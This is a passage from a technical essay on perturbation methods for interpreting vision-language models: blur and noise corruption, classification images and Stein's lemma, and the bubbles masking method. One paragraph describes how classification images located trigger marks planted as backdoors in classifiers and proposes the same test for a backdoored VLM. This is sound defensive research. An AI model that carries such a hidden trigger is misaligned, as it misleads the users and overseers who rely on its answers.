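Here $x$ is the stimulus strength and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, where $\alpha$ sets its position and $\beta$ sets its steepness. The guess rate $\gamma$ is the performance without a usable stimulus, which is 0.5 when an observer chooses between two options. The lapse rate $\lambda$ covers errors unrelated to the stimulus, so performance reaches only $1-\lambda$ even with a perfect stimulus. For corrupted images, $x$ has to fall as the corruption grows. With blur, one could use $x = -\log_2 \sigma$, which rises by 1 whenever $\sigma$ halves.

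Two corruptions match when they give the same $\psi$. Suppose a model answers 96% of two-option questions correctly on clean images, so that $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.04$. An accuracy of 73% then corresponds to $F = 0.5$, the midpoint of the curve. If blur reaches its midpoint at σ = 8 and pixel noise at a standard deviation of 90, those strengths match. Matched strengths need not stay in proportion at other accuracies. If $F$ is a logistic curve with a steepness of 1 for blur and 2 for noise, reaching 85% accuracy requires reducing blur by more than half, to σ = 3.6, but noise by only a third, to 60.

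The lapse rate is hard to estimate for human observers. According to the website of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, researchers often let the lapse rate vary in the fit without having collected data near the top of the curve, where the information about it lies. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, questions an influential claim that letting it vary makes the threshold estimate essentially unbiased. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* describes the guess rate as the rate of "seen" responses at zero intensity and the lapse rate as the rate of "not seen" responses at high intensities. For a VLM, the corresponding stimuli are blank and clean images. An experimenter can run both, so the estimation problem is easier to avoid than with human observers.

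Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, fitted psychometric functions to eight open VLMs. They showed each model noise patterns restricted to a narrow band of spatial frequencies, varied the contrast, and asked in 25 phrasings whether the image contained a pattern. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered "yes" half the time. The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so human eyesight is a poor guide to how badly a corruption affects a given model. Some models' answers also depended heavily on the phrasing. However, the fitted function has no guess rate, so a model inclined to answer "yes" to anything would look unusually sensitive.

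They also tested whether corruptions with equal pixel error do equal damage. In photographs of ten kinds of object, they either removed one frequency band or added noise to it, adjusting the strength so that every version differed from the original by the same root-mean-square error. In the two models they present, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, accuracy fell most when they corrupted the bands to which the model was most sensitive, and adding noise did more harm than filtering. Corruptions matched by pixel error would therefore still differ in how much they harm the model's accuracy, which is what matters for tracing.

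Bhutani and colleagues matched their corruptions at one point on the curve, choosing severities that lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Corruptions that lower accuracy equally can still affect different questions. For example, blur may make a model fail on questions about signs, while noise may make it fail on questions about small objects. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found an extreme case in image classifiers when they asked people and three networks to sort degraded photographs into 16 categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything, while scrambling the phases of the wave patterns that make up each image made it favour "dog" or "bird". A model that answers "bottle" to everything performs near chance on average but still gets the bottles right, so those images have no lost answer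 to restore.

Matching the clean-corrupted gap on each question is therefore safer. This is fairly easy with a VLM because one run gives a logit difference, whereas a person gives only a yes or no and has to repeat the trial many times. An experimenter could adjust σ for each image until the logit difference falls to half its clean value, and do the same with noise.

### Noise and blur in three studies from 2026

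The May 2026 hallucination study, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, shows why token noise remains popular. It uses POPE, a benchmark of yes-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The version it uses asks about absent objects that often appear with those present, such as a fork when the photograph shows a plate. Making image pairs would mean inserting or removing an object in each of 1,000 photographs. The researchers instead added token noise at three standard deviations in five VLMs and restored one attention or MLP layer at a time. They compared the effects on questions the model had answered correctly with those on questions where it had reported an absent object.

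Between 26 and 48 components per model had clearly different effects in the two groups. The researchers assigned those with larger effects on correct answers to a grounding pathway and the others to a hallucination pathway. When they tested this division on intact images, scaling down the outputs of the hallucination pathway reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Scaling down random components did not produce a similar reduction in hallucinations. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance. The method worked least well on LLaVA-v1.6, where scaling down all 30 hallucination components lowered accuracy by 9 points. Scaling down only the ten strongest avoided this loss and lowered the hallucination rate from 5% to 3%, a difference of at most eight answers in a test set of 400.

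Because these tests involve no noise, they are good evidence that tracing with noise found components that matter, but they cannot show whether it missed others. Accuracy under noise fell to chance even in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose DeepStack features stay clean. But a model that answered "no" for every noisy image would also score 50% on a balanced set, and it would still be right about every absent object. The study also reports that restoring grounding components pushes the model towards the wrong answer on hallucinated questions, and suggests that these components have come to follow the model's language-based expectations. This may have a simpler explanation, because the clean run itself gives the wrong answer on those questions, and restoring any component that helps carry that answer should have the same effect.

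Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (October 2026) used graded blur in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* to study how models weigh images against text, without any patching. Each of their 2,765 examples pairs an image with a passage that supports a different answer, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a description of a grey one. They blurred the image at six levels from σ = 0 to 32 pixels, replaced from 0% to 100% of the passage's words with random ones, and ran four VLMs on all 36 combinations. Scanned documents had about 15 times as many pixels as ordinary photographs, so they first resized every image to the equivalent of about 525 × 525 pixels. Otherwise, a blur of σ = 2 on a scan would have had the effect of about σ = 0.5 on the resized version.

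To predict a model's preference, they measured the evidence from each source alone, as the shift in the log-odds of the two answers compared with the question by itself. With $e_T$ for the passage, $e_V$ for the image and $\pi_0$ for the question alone, their model is

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

The two weights were fitted on combinations where at most one source was degraded, then used to predict the 25 combinations where both were. The predictions explained from 69% (Gemma3-4B) to 86% (GLM-4.6V-Flash) of the variation in the models' preferences. A rule that follows the more confident source did much worse. The effect of a given blur depended strongly on the task. When the passage was intact, a blur of σ = 2 was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from the image's answer to the passage's on documents, but on photographs the model shifted gradually as the blur increased.

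The old weights also predicted preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones when Barua and colleagues blackened random pixels instead of blurring the images, and weakened the passages instead of scrambling them. This suggests that blurred and blackened images influence the answer about equally when they leave equal evidence, which supports matching corruptions by effect. Different components may still be responsible in each case.

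Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the image that the question asks about. An object detector located the thing named in the question, a segmentation model outlined it, and Zhang blurred that region with σ = 20. Zhang then measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the blur, which is 0 if the probabilities don't change. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, the divergence was below 0.05 on 40% to 97% of questions. In a check on 200 images with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole image left the divergence below 0.05 in only 6% of cases.

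Zhang argues that the vision encoder registers the change but the language model does not use it. On 83 images with little change in output, a simple classifier trained on each encoder's features distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. But guessing would score 50%, and detecting blur is a different task from answering the question. A region blurred at σ = 20 can keep its colour and rough shape, and its surroundings may reveal the answer. Also, half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, yet the detector found a region in more than 97% of cases. For many of those questions it must have outlined something else, and there is no reason for blurring that to change a correct "no".

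Repeating the analysis at σ = 10 and σ = 40 gave similar rankings of the images, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.97, so the ranking is fairly stable, whatever its cause. A local blur often leaves no gap for patching to recover, so an experimenter has to check each question for a gap before tracing.

### Too strong or too weak

The main objection to generic corruption is that it pushes the model off-distribution when strong and leaves too small a gap to measure when weak. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer image pairs because of the first problem. The two problems can also occur together. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, token noise at three standard deviations changed the logit difference by a median of 2.7, 2.8 and 5.6 in three models, compared with 8.6, 7.1 and 17.4 for image pairs.

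How far off-distribution a corruption is depends on the model's training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and found that it performed at chance on images with uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. This suggests that one kind of noise can be off-distribution for a network that handles another well, but the networks were older classifiers, so the result may not hold for current VLMs. Photographs on the web are often out of focus but rarely have independent noise on every pixel, so moderate blur is probably closer to a VLM's training data than white noise is, and both are probably closer than noise on the tokens.

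Averaging over noise samples can help when the noise is weak. In the earlier example, where the gap was 0.04 and a fresh noise sample could shift recovery by 0.5, averaging over 25 independent samples reduces the uncertainty to about 0.1. Averaging the numerators and the gaps separately before dividing is better, because otherwise one sample with a tiny gap can dominate the result. Blur gives the same image every time, so an experimenter using it can average only over images or questions.

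However, a weak corruption removes only a little information, no matter how precisely its effect is measured. If some components can substitute for each other, their effects may stay hidden until the image is badly damaged, and no amount of averaging at low strength will reveal them. An experimenter can instead trace at several matched strengths. If the same components stand out from the weakest measurable corruption to the strongest, extreme internal states are unlikely to be the cause. A component that stands out only under heavy noise is harder to interpret, because it may be a backup that the model uses when the image is poor or a side effect of the noise.

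## The case for random noise fields: classification images

Noise can also help measure which parts of an image influence an observer's answers. In a classification-image experiment, the experimenter adds noise weak enough that the observer still answers correctly most of the time, and records the noise field and the answer on each trial. If an observer tends to answer "brown" when the noise happens to brighten the cow's flank, the flank's brightness probably influences the answer.

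An image pair varies only the one property that the experimenter chose. Random noise varies every position at once, so it can reveal an influence that nobody thought to test. Weak noise also keeps the input close to an ordinary photograph, so it is less likely to push a model off-distribution.

### From tones to lines

In 1971, Ahumada and Lovell asked listeners to detect a tone in noise and related the listeners' ratings to the energy of each noise sample in different frequency bands. A band mattered if extra energy there made listeners more confident they had heard the tone. Ahumada introduced the technique to vision research in 1996, as Borji and Lin (2019) recount in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. His observers judged whether two short lines were aligned or slightly offset while noise partly hid them.

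Physiologists apply the same principle to single neurons, using the neuron's spikes instead of an observer's answers. *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology* (Ringach and Shapley, 2004) reviews how white noise helped map receptive fields, the patterns of light to which visual neurons respond. A researcher studying a VLM can use either the model's answers or the activity of a unit inside it.

When the response is yes or no, the noise has to be strong enough to change some answers. SPIE's *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis* describes the method as comparing images that the observer scored correctly with images the observer scored incorrectly, which is impossible if the observer never makes a mistake. A VLM's logit difference changes even when its answer doesn't, so the noise can be much weaker.

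### Four averages

Suppose an experimenter has a picture of a black cow (signal 1) and one of a brown cow (signal 2). On each trial, the experimenter adds a fresh noise field to one of them and asks for the cow's colour. Each trial falls into one of four classes, according to the signal and the response. If $\bar{n}^{sr}$ is the mean noise field over all trials with signal $s$ and response $r$, the classification image is

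$$c = (\bar{n}^{12} + \bar{n}^{22}) - (\bar{n}^{11} + \bar{n}^{21}).$$

The classification image is the average noise that accompanied the answer "brown" minus the average noise that accompanied "black". A positive value means brighter noise at that position went with "brown", and a value near zero means the noise there made no difference on average. The averages include only the noise, because the cows would otherwise appear in the classification image.

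The formula works for an observer who adds up weighted brightness values. Let $I_s$ be the picture with signal $s$, $w$ the template and $\varepsilon$ the internal noise. The observer computes

$$d = w \cdot (I_s + n) + \varepsilon$$

and answers "brown" if $d$ exceeds some criterion. Any noise field $n$ is the sum of a multiple of $w$ and a remainder perpendicular to $w$. The remainder adds nothing to $w \cdot n$, so it cannot affect the answer. With white Gaussian noise, it is also statistically independent of $w \cdot n$, so it averages to zero within each of the four classes. That leaves

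$$\bar{n}^{sr} \approx k_{sr}\, w,$$

where $k_{sr}$ is positive for the answer "brown" and negative for "black". The estimator subtracts the negative terms, so all four contributions add up to a positive multiple of the template.

Errors are especially informative. Suppose there is no internal noise and the observer is right on 84% of trials with each cow. On correct trials, the noise's contribution $w \cdot n$ averages 0.3 standard deviations towards the right answer. On error trials, it averages 1.5 standard deviations towards the wrong one, because only fairly misleading noise can cause an error. Errors are rarer, so their average is less precise, but the formula still gives it the same weight as the average for correct trials.

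That weighting is close to the best possible for an unbiased observer, because the stronger effect on error trials offsets their smaller number. It is no longer the best when the observer favours one answer. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler's 2002 paper on optimal methods explains how to weight the averages in such cases. If a model answers "brown" for 98% of the brown cows and for half of the black ones, trials with black cows should have about eight times as much weight as trials with brown cows, because the noise rarely affects the model's answer for brown cows. Murray's 2011 review of the method also covers a simpler estimator, which ignores the signal and subtracts the mean noise for one response from the mean noise for the other. It too recovers the template of a linear observer, but it gives error trials less weight.

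An experimenter can also present two noisy images and ask which one shows the brown cow. Abbey, Eckstein and Bochud (1999), in *Estimation of human-observer templates in two-alternative forced-choice experiments*, extended the method to this design and checked their procedure on a known linear strategy before applying it to people. Abbey and Eckstein (2002), in *Classification image analysis*, added statistical tests and a case study on detecting a faint Gaussian spot. The analysis uses the difference between the two noise fields, $n_{\text{brown}} - n_{\text{black}}$. The mean difference on correct trials minus the mean difference on incorrect trials is again proportional to the template. This design removes the effect of an observer's general preference for "brown". A VLM may still prefer whichever image comes first, so the order should vary at random.

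### Stein's lemma

A VLM is not a linear observer, but the relation between noise and response still has a precise meaning for it. Let $g(n)$ be any number the model computes from an image with noise $n$ added, such as the logit difference between "brown" and "black". If the noise is white and Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ at each position, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(n, g(n)) = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla g(n)].$$

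By Stein's lemma, the covariance between the noise and the output, divided by the noise variance, equals the model's average gradient over the noisy versions of the image. The gradient $\nabla g$ lists how fast the output changes with the brightness of each position.

The proof for a single position takes one integration by parts. The Gaussian density $p(x)$ satisfies $p'(x) = -x\,p(x)/\sigma^2$, so

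$$\int x\, g(x)\, p(x)\, dx = -\sigma^2 \int g(x)\, p'(x)\, dx = \sigma^2 \int g'(x)\, p(x)\, dx.$$

The left side is the covariance because the noise has a mean of zero. The right side is the variance times the average slope. The same argument applies to each position and requires only that $g$ doesn't jump or grow extremely fast. For a yes-or-no answer, $g$ can be the probability of a "yes", which internal noise usually makes smooth.

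The noise level determines how wide a range of images the map averages over. With very weak noise, the map shows the model's sensitivity to small changes in the original photograph. With strong noise, it averages over many degraded versions of the photograph, which the model may process differently. Two maps of the same model made at different noise levels can therefore differ even if both are correct.

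The lemma also shows which nonlinearities preserve the map's pattern. If the output is $f(w \cdot n)$ for some curve $f$, its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. The average gradient is therefore also a multiple of $w$, and it is zero only if the rising and falling parts of the curve cancel. The curve that converts a logit difference into a probability only rises, so for a model that was linear up to that point, the conversion would just rescale the map.

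### A four-position example

Suppose a model's answer about a cow's colour depends on how bright the cow is compared with the grass. The image has four positions (the cow, the grass and two patches of sky), and the model's template is $(2, -1, 0, 0)$. The noise at each position is independent and has a variance of 1. The noise field $(0.5, -0.3, 1.2, -0.8)$ changes the output by 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3, towards "brown". The sky has no effect because its weights are 0.

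If the experimenter records the output itself, the covariance with the noise is $(2, -1, 0, 0)$, which is exactly the template. If the response is only +1 for "brown" or −1 for "black", with no bias, the covariance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{w}{|w|} = 0.80 \times \frac{(2, -1, 0, 0)}{2.24} \approx (0.71, -0.36, 0, 0).$$

The cow still has twice the weight of the grass, with the opposite sign, but the overall scale has changed. A template of $(4, -2, 0, 0)$ would give the same answer on every trial and so the same map, which means we can recover only relative weights from two-valued answers.

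Internal noise shrinks the map further. If the internal noise has the same variance as the template's response to the external noise, the map is about $(0.50, -0.25, 0, 0)$. Sampling a VLM's answer from its probabilities adds internal noise, which an experimenter can avoid by reading the logits instead.

Recovering the map from two-valued answers depends on the noise being Gaussian, or at least spherically symmetric (equally likely in every direction). Suppose the noise at each position is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The cow then contributes 2 or −2 to the output and the grass contributes 1 or −1, so the output always has the same sign as the cow's contribution. The map becomes $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the grass seems irrelevant. This noise is white and has the same variance as before, so checking its spectrum would not reveal the problem. The distortion mostly disappears with hundreds of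 positions of similar weight, and it doesn't arise for a linear model if the continuous output is used. Clipping can cause similar trouble in very dark or bright areas, which is another reason to keep the noise weak.

### Coloured noise

Noise is coloured when neighbouring positions tend to vary together. If $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, Stein's lemma becomes

$$\operatorname{Cov}(n, g(n)) = \Sigma\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla g(n)].$$

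The raw map now mixes each position's influence with that of its neighbours. In the example above, suppose the noise on the grass and the noise on the first patch of sky have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance with the continuous output becomes $(2, -1, -0.5, 0)$, and the sky appears to matter because it tends to brighten along with the grass. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ restores $(2, -1, 0, 0)$.

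*Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* makes this correction trial by trial, replacing each noise field $n$ with $q = \Sigma^{-1} n$ before applying the four-average formula. If the response is continuous, the experimenter can make the same correction by linearly regressing the response on the noise. Borji and Lin note that this regression is equivalent to dividing out the covariance measured in the sample.

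The correction works poorly at spatial frequencies where the noise has little power, and it can recover nothing at frequencies where the noise has none. If an experimenter blurs white noise with σ = 4 pixels and then divides out the covariance, the sampling error at one cycle per 14 pixels is about five times as large as it would be with the original white noise.

Coloured noise can still suit VLMs better than white noise. White pixel noise largely averages out within a patch, so it hardly disturbs a model that relies on the average brightness of patches. An experimenter can avoid this by shifting the brightness of each patch by a single random amount. For LLaVA-1.5, the noise field then has 576 values, rather than the 112,896 needed for independent noise on every pixel. Each value in the resulting classification image is the sum of the pixel weights within a patch. If the model relies on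 a fine edge, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, the weights can cancel and make the patch look unimportant.

The colour of the noise may also change the observer's strategy. Conrey and Gold (2009) asked people to recognise striped patches and three-dimensional objects in filtered noise. Relative to an ideal observer, people were most efficient in low-frequency noise, less efficient in white noise and least efficient in high-frequency noise. Their classification images suggested that they used different strategies in low-frequency and white noise. Dividing out the covariance corrects for correlations in the noise, but it does not reveal what strategy the observer would have used in a different kind of noise. If VLMs adapt in a similar way, maps made with two kinds of noise could differ even if both are accurate.

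### When the linear map fails

Human observers often depart from the linear model even in simple tasks. In *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada reanalysed data on aligned and offset lines and rejected the best linear model, even after fitting it to each observer separately. The first nonlinearity they tested was uncertainty about position, where an observer looks for the same feature in several places.

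*The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* concludes that template matching cannot account for human vision, even though its task encouraged observers to use a template. Observers saw two noisy patterns for 80 milliseconds each, half a second apart, and chose the one that contained a vertical striped target. Copies of the target stayed above and below the noise as a reminder.

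The textbook chapter *Neural Encoding II* (2000) gives an example in which a linear filter predicts a neuron's firing rate from the velocity of a moving image. The prediction is good where the rate changes slowly but misses fast fluctuations. Applying a curve to the filter's output is enough to correct some of these errors, but others may require terms that depend on two or more inputs at once.

The linear map fails when a unit's response does not depend on the sign of contrast. Suppose a unit detects the boundary between the cow and the grass and responds equally whether the cow is lighter or darker. Its output could be $(w \cdot n)^2$, with $w = (2, -1, 0, 0)$ as before. Reversing the sign of every noise value leaves the output unchanged, so each noise field cancels its negative in the average. The gradient, $2(w \cdot n)\,w$, also averages to zero, so the map is blank however many trials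 the experimenter runs.

A second-order analysis looks at products of noise values. With unit white noise, a version of Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g(n)\,(n n^{\top} - I)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 g(n)],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 g$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For the boundary detector, this matrix is $2 w w^{\top}$. It has 8 for the cow, 2 for the grass and −4 for the pair, with zeros everywhere else. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along $(2, -1, 0, 0)$. This recovers the template except for its overall sign, which the unit ignores anyway.

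With yes-or-no responses, experimenters can compare the covariance of the noise fields that preceded each answer. Neri and Heeger (2002) compared only the variance at each position and time. Their observers looked for a briefly flashed bar among other bars whose brightness changed at random. Neri and Heeger concluded that the visual system first locates possible targets by their contrast energy, regardless of sign, and identifies them about 100 milliseconds later. An analysis that only averaged the noise could have missed the first stage.

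Variances alone are not always enough. If the question is whether two cows are the same colour, the answer depends on whether both are bright or both are dark, which is roughly the product $n_1 n_2$ when both start from a middle grey. Neither the mean nor the variance at either cow is informative, and only the matrix entry for the pair differs from zero. Measuring every pair takes much more data, because with 576 patches the matrix has 166,176 separate entries.

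A strong signal can make a nonlinear observer look linear. If the cow in a photograph is already lighter than the grass, weak noise only makes the boundary stronger or weaker, and the boundary detector gives an ordinary map proportional to $w$. If the cow is darker than the grass, the map has the opposite sign. Pooling photographs of both kinds could therefore give a blank map even if the model relies on the boundary in every photograph. Tjan and Nandy use a fixed signal in a related way for observers who are uncertain about position. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* reports that they analyse the noise that covered the target on incorrect trials. For a VLM, the simplest precaution is to make a separate map for each photograph and compare the maps before averaging them.

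### Early tests on neural networks

Borji and Lin applied these methods to image classifiers in 2019, four years before researchers extended causal tracing to VLMs. In one experiment, a convolutional network (CNN) classified handwritten digits mixed with noise, either as 1 or 7 or as 5 or 6. Borji and Lin computed classification images from about 10 million trials, and these maps highlighted the regions that distinguish the two digits. When the images contained only noise, the maps were fainter but similar, so the result did not depend much on the noise level for these small networks.

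Borji and Lin showed 1 million images of white noise to a CNN that recognised digits with 99.2% accuracy. They averaged the noise images that the network assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like the digits, even though the network classified most of the noise as 8. Averages from a logistic regression, a linear classifier that reached 92.5% accuracy, did not look like digits. They suggested that CNNs may extract features in a similar way to human vision.

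In their own results, a map's appearance seems to be a poor guide to how informative it is. They used the averages as templates and assigned each test digit to the template it matched best. They classified 25.8% of the digits correctly with the digit-like averages from the CNN and 47.6% with the unrecognisable ones from logistic regression. Guessing would give 10%. This test favours logistic regression, which is itself a form of template matching, but a map can still carry a lot of information about a classifier without resembling anything to a person.

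The logistic regression's actual weights scored 83.8% in the same test. Part of this loss probably comes from the competition between ten classes. By Stein's lemma, the average noise for one class reflects its weights minus those of the classes it competes with under noise. If a classifier labels most noise as an 8, the map for 3 will mainly show what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Similarly, when a VLM is asked an open question, the map for "brown" depends on whether the noise switches its answer between "brown" and "black" or between "brown" and "white", so the experimenter should fix the alternative in advance.

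Pure noise worked much less well on networks trained on photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the averages did not resemble the objects. Borji and Lin suggest this is because the objects are less consistently aligned than handwritten digits. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used 1 million noise images with some of the structure of photographs, at a much lower resolution than the networks had been trained on. ResNet-152 never chose 564 of the classes, and template matching with its averages was 0.18% accurate, compared with 0.1% for guessing. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet gave every noise image the same label, so the noise could not be compared between labels. These failures come from combining pure noise with a single label as the response. Adding weak noise to a real photograph and measuring a logit difference would avoid both problems.

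Experimenters also need to be careful with noise that has the structure of photographs. When Borji and Lin built noise from patterns common in the digit images, accuracy with the CNN's averages rose from 25.8% to 35.5%, and the maps looked more like digits. But some of that resemblance will come from the noise itself unless the experimenter divides out the noise's covariance.

The strongest evidence in the paper comes from networks with a known flaw. Borji and Lin placed a small cross in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and labelled those images as ones. The network classified normal digits almost perfectly but misclassified every zero with a cross as a one. Its classification images showed a strong response in that corner. The method also located a different mark that made a network misclassify 8s as 9s, and one that made a network misclassify CIFAR-10 birds as cats.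 Because Borji and Lin had added the marks, they knew where the classification images should show a response. The same test would work on a VLM fine-tuned to answer "brown" whenever a photograph contains a particular mark.

### From image regions to components

A classification image shows which parts of the input matter, whereas causal tracing looks for the internal components that carry the answer. Stein's lemma can connect the two because $g$ can be the activity of any unit in the network. Borji and Lin related white noise to the responses of individual CNN units and recovered filters that matched the trained ones. A unit that no noise field activates has a constant response and therefore no map. In their CIFAR-10 network, the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input, left some filters inactive, so they first had to replace it.

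A unit can respond to the cow without affecting the answer, so a map of its activity is not evidence that the model uses it. Patching can supply that evidence. Let $g(n)$ be the logit difference for a noisy photograph, and let $g_c(n)$ be the logit difference for the same noisy photograph when the experimenter restores component $c$ to its clean state. Applying Stein's lemma to both gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(n,\, g - g_c) = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla g - \nabla g_c].$$

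The difference between the two maps shows how much of each region's influence depends on the component being free to vary. If the full map is $(2, -1, 0, 0)$ and the map with the component restored is $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, the component carries the comparison with the grass but not the brightness of the cow. An ordinary recovery score is a single number, so it cannot show which of the two the component carries.

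This design also avoids dividing by a small gap between clean and corrupted runs. Weak noise raises the logit difference about as often as it lowers it, so the average gap can be close to zero, which makes recovery meaningless. The covariance is unaffected because it relates each rise or fall to the noise that produced it. As in ordinary patching, however, a component may seem unimportant if other components can perform the same function.

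Weak noise makes a cow in a photograph slightly brighter or darker but never removes it. If a VLM has to say whether the photograph contains a cow, these changes may barely affect its answer, so the classification image may have weights near zero over the cow even though the answer depends on it. Measuring the effect of the cow's presence requires a perturbation that can hide it, such as the random masks of the bubbles method.

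## The case for random masks: bubbles and its successors

A random mask hides some parts of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. An experimenter runs the model with many different masks and compares its answers when a region is visible and when it is hidden. If "brown" scores higher on average when the cow's flank is visible, the flank matters for the answer.

Supporters of masks see random masking as the most direct way to find out which regions matter. Unlike noise or blur, a mask can remove the cow completely while every visible pixel keeps its original value. The experimenter also doesn't have to guess which objects are worth removing, as they would with inpainting.

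### How bubbles works

The psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced the bubbles method in 2001 to find out which parts of a face people use to recognise it. On each trial, the observer sees a face through a grey screen with a few openings, or bubbles, at random positions. Each bubble is clear in the centre and fades to grey along a Gaussian curve.

In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) applied bubbles to ten faces, each either happy or neutral. They split 45 students into three groups: one judged each face's identity, one its gender, and one whether it was expressive. To tell whether people relied on fine detail or coarse shape, the researchers separated each picture into six bands of spatial frequency and showed five of them through different openings. They left the coarsest band fully visible because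 it carries no information about identity.

The number of openings sets the difficulty. Bonnar and colleagues adjusted the number to keep accuracy at about 75%, because the answers of a person who is always right, or always guessing, don't show which openings help. On average, people needed 33 openings to judge identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression.

To make the map, the researchers added up the masks from correct trials and divided the result by the sum of all the masks. If $m_i$ is the transparency of a mask at position $i$, the map is

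$$B_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct trials}} m_i}{\sum_{\text{all trials}} m_i}.$$

This is roughly the observer's accuracy when position $i$ is visible. It is about 0.75, the overall accuracy, for an irrelevant position and higher for a helpful one. At the finest scale, people used the eyes, mouth and chin to identify a face, the eye on the left of the picture to judge gender, and the mouth to judge expression. A simulated observer that matched the visible parts against stored pictures relied on partly different regions, so the human maps show more than where the pictures differ.

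### The dispute of 2004

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, argued that bubbles recovers less information than a classification image and can change how people do the task. They began with a linear observer with template $w$. If this observer has to tell picture $I_1$ from picture $I_2$ and favours neither answer, the expected map is

$$\mathbb{E}[B] = u + v \cdot b * b * \big(w \circ (I_2 - I_1)\big).$$

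Here $\circ$ multiplies two images position by position, $b\,*$ blurs an image with the shape of one bubble, and $u$ and $v$ are constants. The double blur limits the detail in the map. Gaussian openings with σ = 20 pixels blur the map with a Gaussian of σ = 20√2 ≈ 28 pixels, twice the width of a patch in LLaVA-1.5.

The more serious problem is that the map contains the template only where the two pictures differ. Suppose the template $w$ is $(2, -1, 0, 0)$ for the cow, the grass and two patches of sky. If the brown cow is 60 levels brighter than the black one in otherwise identical pictures, $w \circ (I_2 - I_1)$ is $(120, 0, 0, 0)$. The grass is missing from the map even though it influences every answer. Uncovering it pushes the answer the same way in both pictures, which helps with one cow and hurts with the other. A classification image would include the grass. For a linear observer,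 an experimenter can therefore calculate the bubbles map from the classification image, but not the reverse.

Murray and Gold then showed that sparse openings can change an observer's strategy. They used patterns of four discs, each with a wedge cut out. When the wedges face inwards, people see the edges of a square that isn't there, and rotating the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin. In a second version, all the wedges face the same way and no square appears, but observers still have to judge the rotation as fat or thin.

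In an earlier experiment with noise, people had used only one disc in the version without a square. When Murray and Gold showed three students this version through about 30 openings, all three used two or three discs, apparently whichever were visible. In the version with a square, the noise experiment had shown that people also use the empty space along the illusory edges. Bubbles can never detect this, because an opening over a blank background looks the same as the mask. The two experiments used different observers and different rotations (10° with bubbles, 1.75° with noise). But Murray had also obtained the noise result with rotations of up to 8°, so the rotation probably doesn't explain the difference.

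Gosselin and Schyns tested their method in 2001 by showing people only the regions of faces that the map marked as helpful. People recognised these faces about as accurately as whole ones. Murray and Gold considered this weak evidence, because someone might normally use one of several redundant features and switch to another when it is hidden. The map would then mark all of them, and accuracy would still be high.

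Gosselin and Schyns defended the method in *No troubles with bubbles*. According to Murray and Gold's *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004), Gosselin and Schyns considered the linear model too limited to set standards for research on visual categorisation. They also argued that an experimenter could recover the template by using single-pixel openings and dividing the map by $I_2 - I_1$. Murray and Gold answered that this division is impossible where the pictures are identical and greatly amplifies errors where they are nearly identical. People often use such places, for example as landmarks for judging where something else is.

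On strategy, Gosselin and Schyns reported a face experiment in which bubbles and noise gave roughly similar results, and noted that people routinely see partly hidden objects. They also found that the contrast energy people needed fell linearly as the number of openings grew, and inferred that people's strategy stayed constant. Murray and Gold replied that everyday objects usually lose one large piece, whereas a bubbles experiment shows a face through about 25 small holes. The linear result came from 400 to 700 tiny openings, so it did little to support the method as researchers had used it. Murray and Gold added that finding a constant strategy in one task does not show that strategies stay constant in others.

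This last argument seems right, and the two sides nearly agreed on a remedy. Gosselin and Schyns thought bubbles were disruptive only if the openings were too large. Murray and Gold proposed randomly changing the contrast at each position by about 10%, which would leave the whole picture visible, and agreed that many tiny openings would have much the same effect.

### What carries over to a fixed network

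The objection about strategy applies to networks too, even though a network with fixed weights cannot get used to the openings, learn from feedback or adopt a new approach after 500 trials. Its computations still depend on its input. If a VLM can read the cow's colour from either the flank or the head, it may use whichever is visible, and sparse openings will make both look important.

But this is easier to check in a network. If the response is the logit difference, the experiment works even when the model makes no mistakes, so an experimenter can hide 5% of the picture at a time and compare the resulting map with one made from sparse openings.

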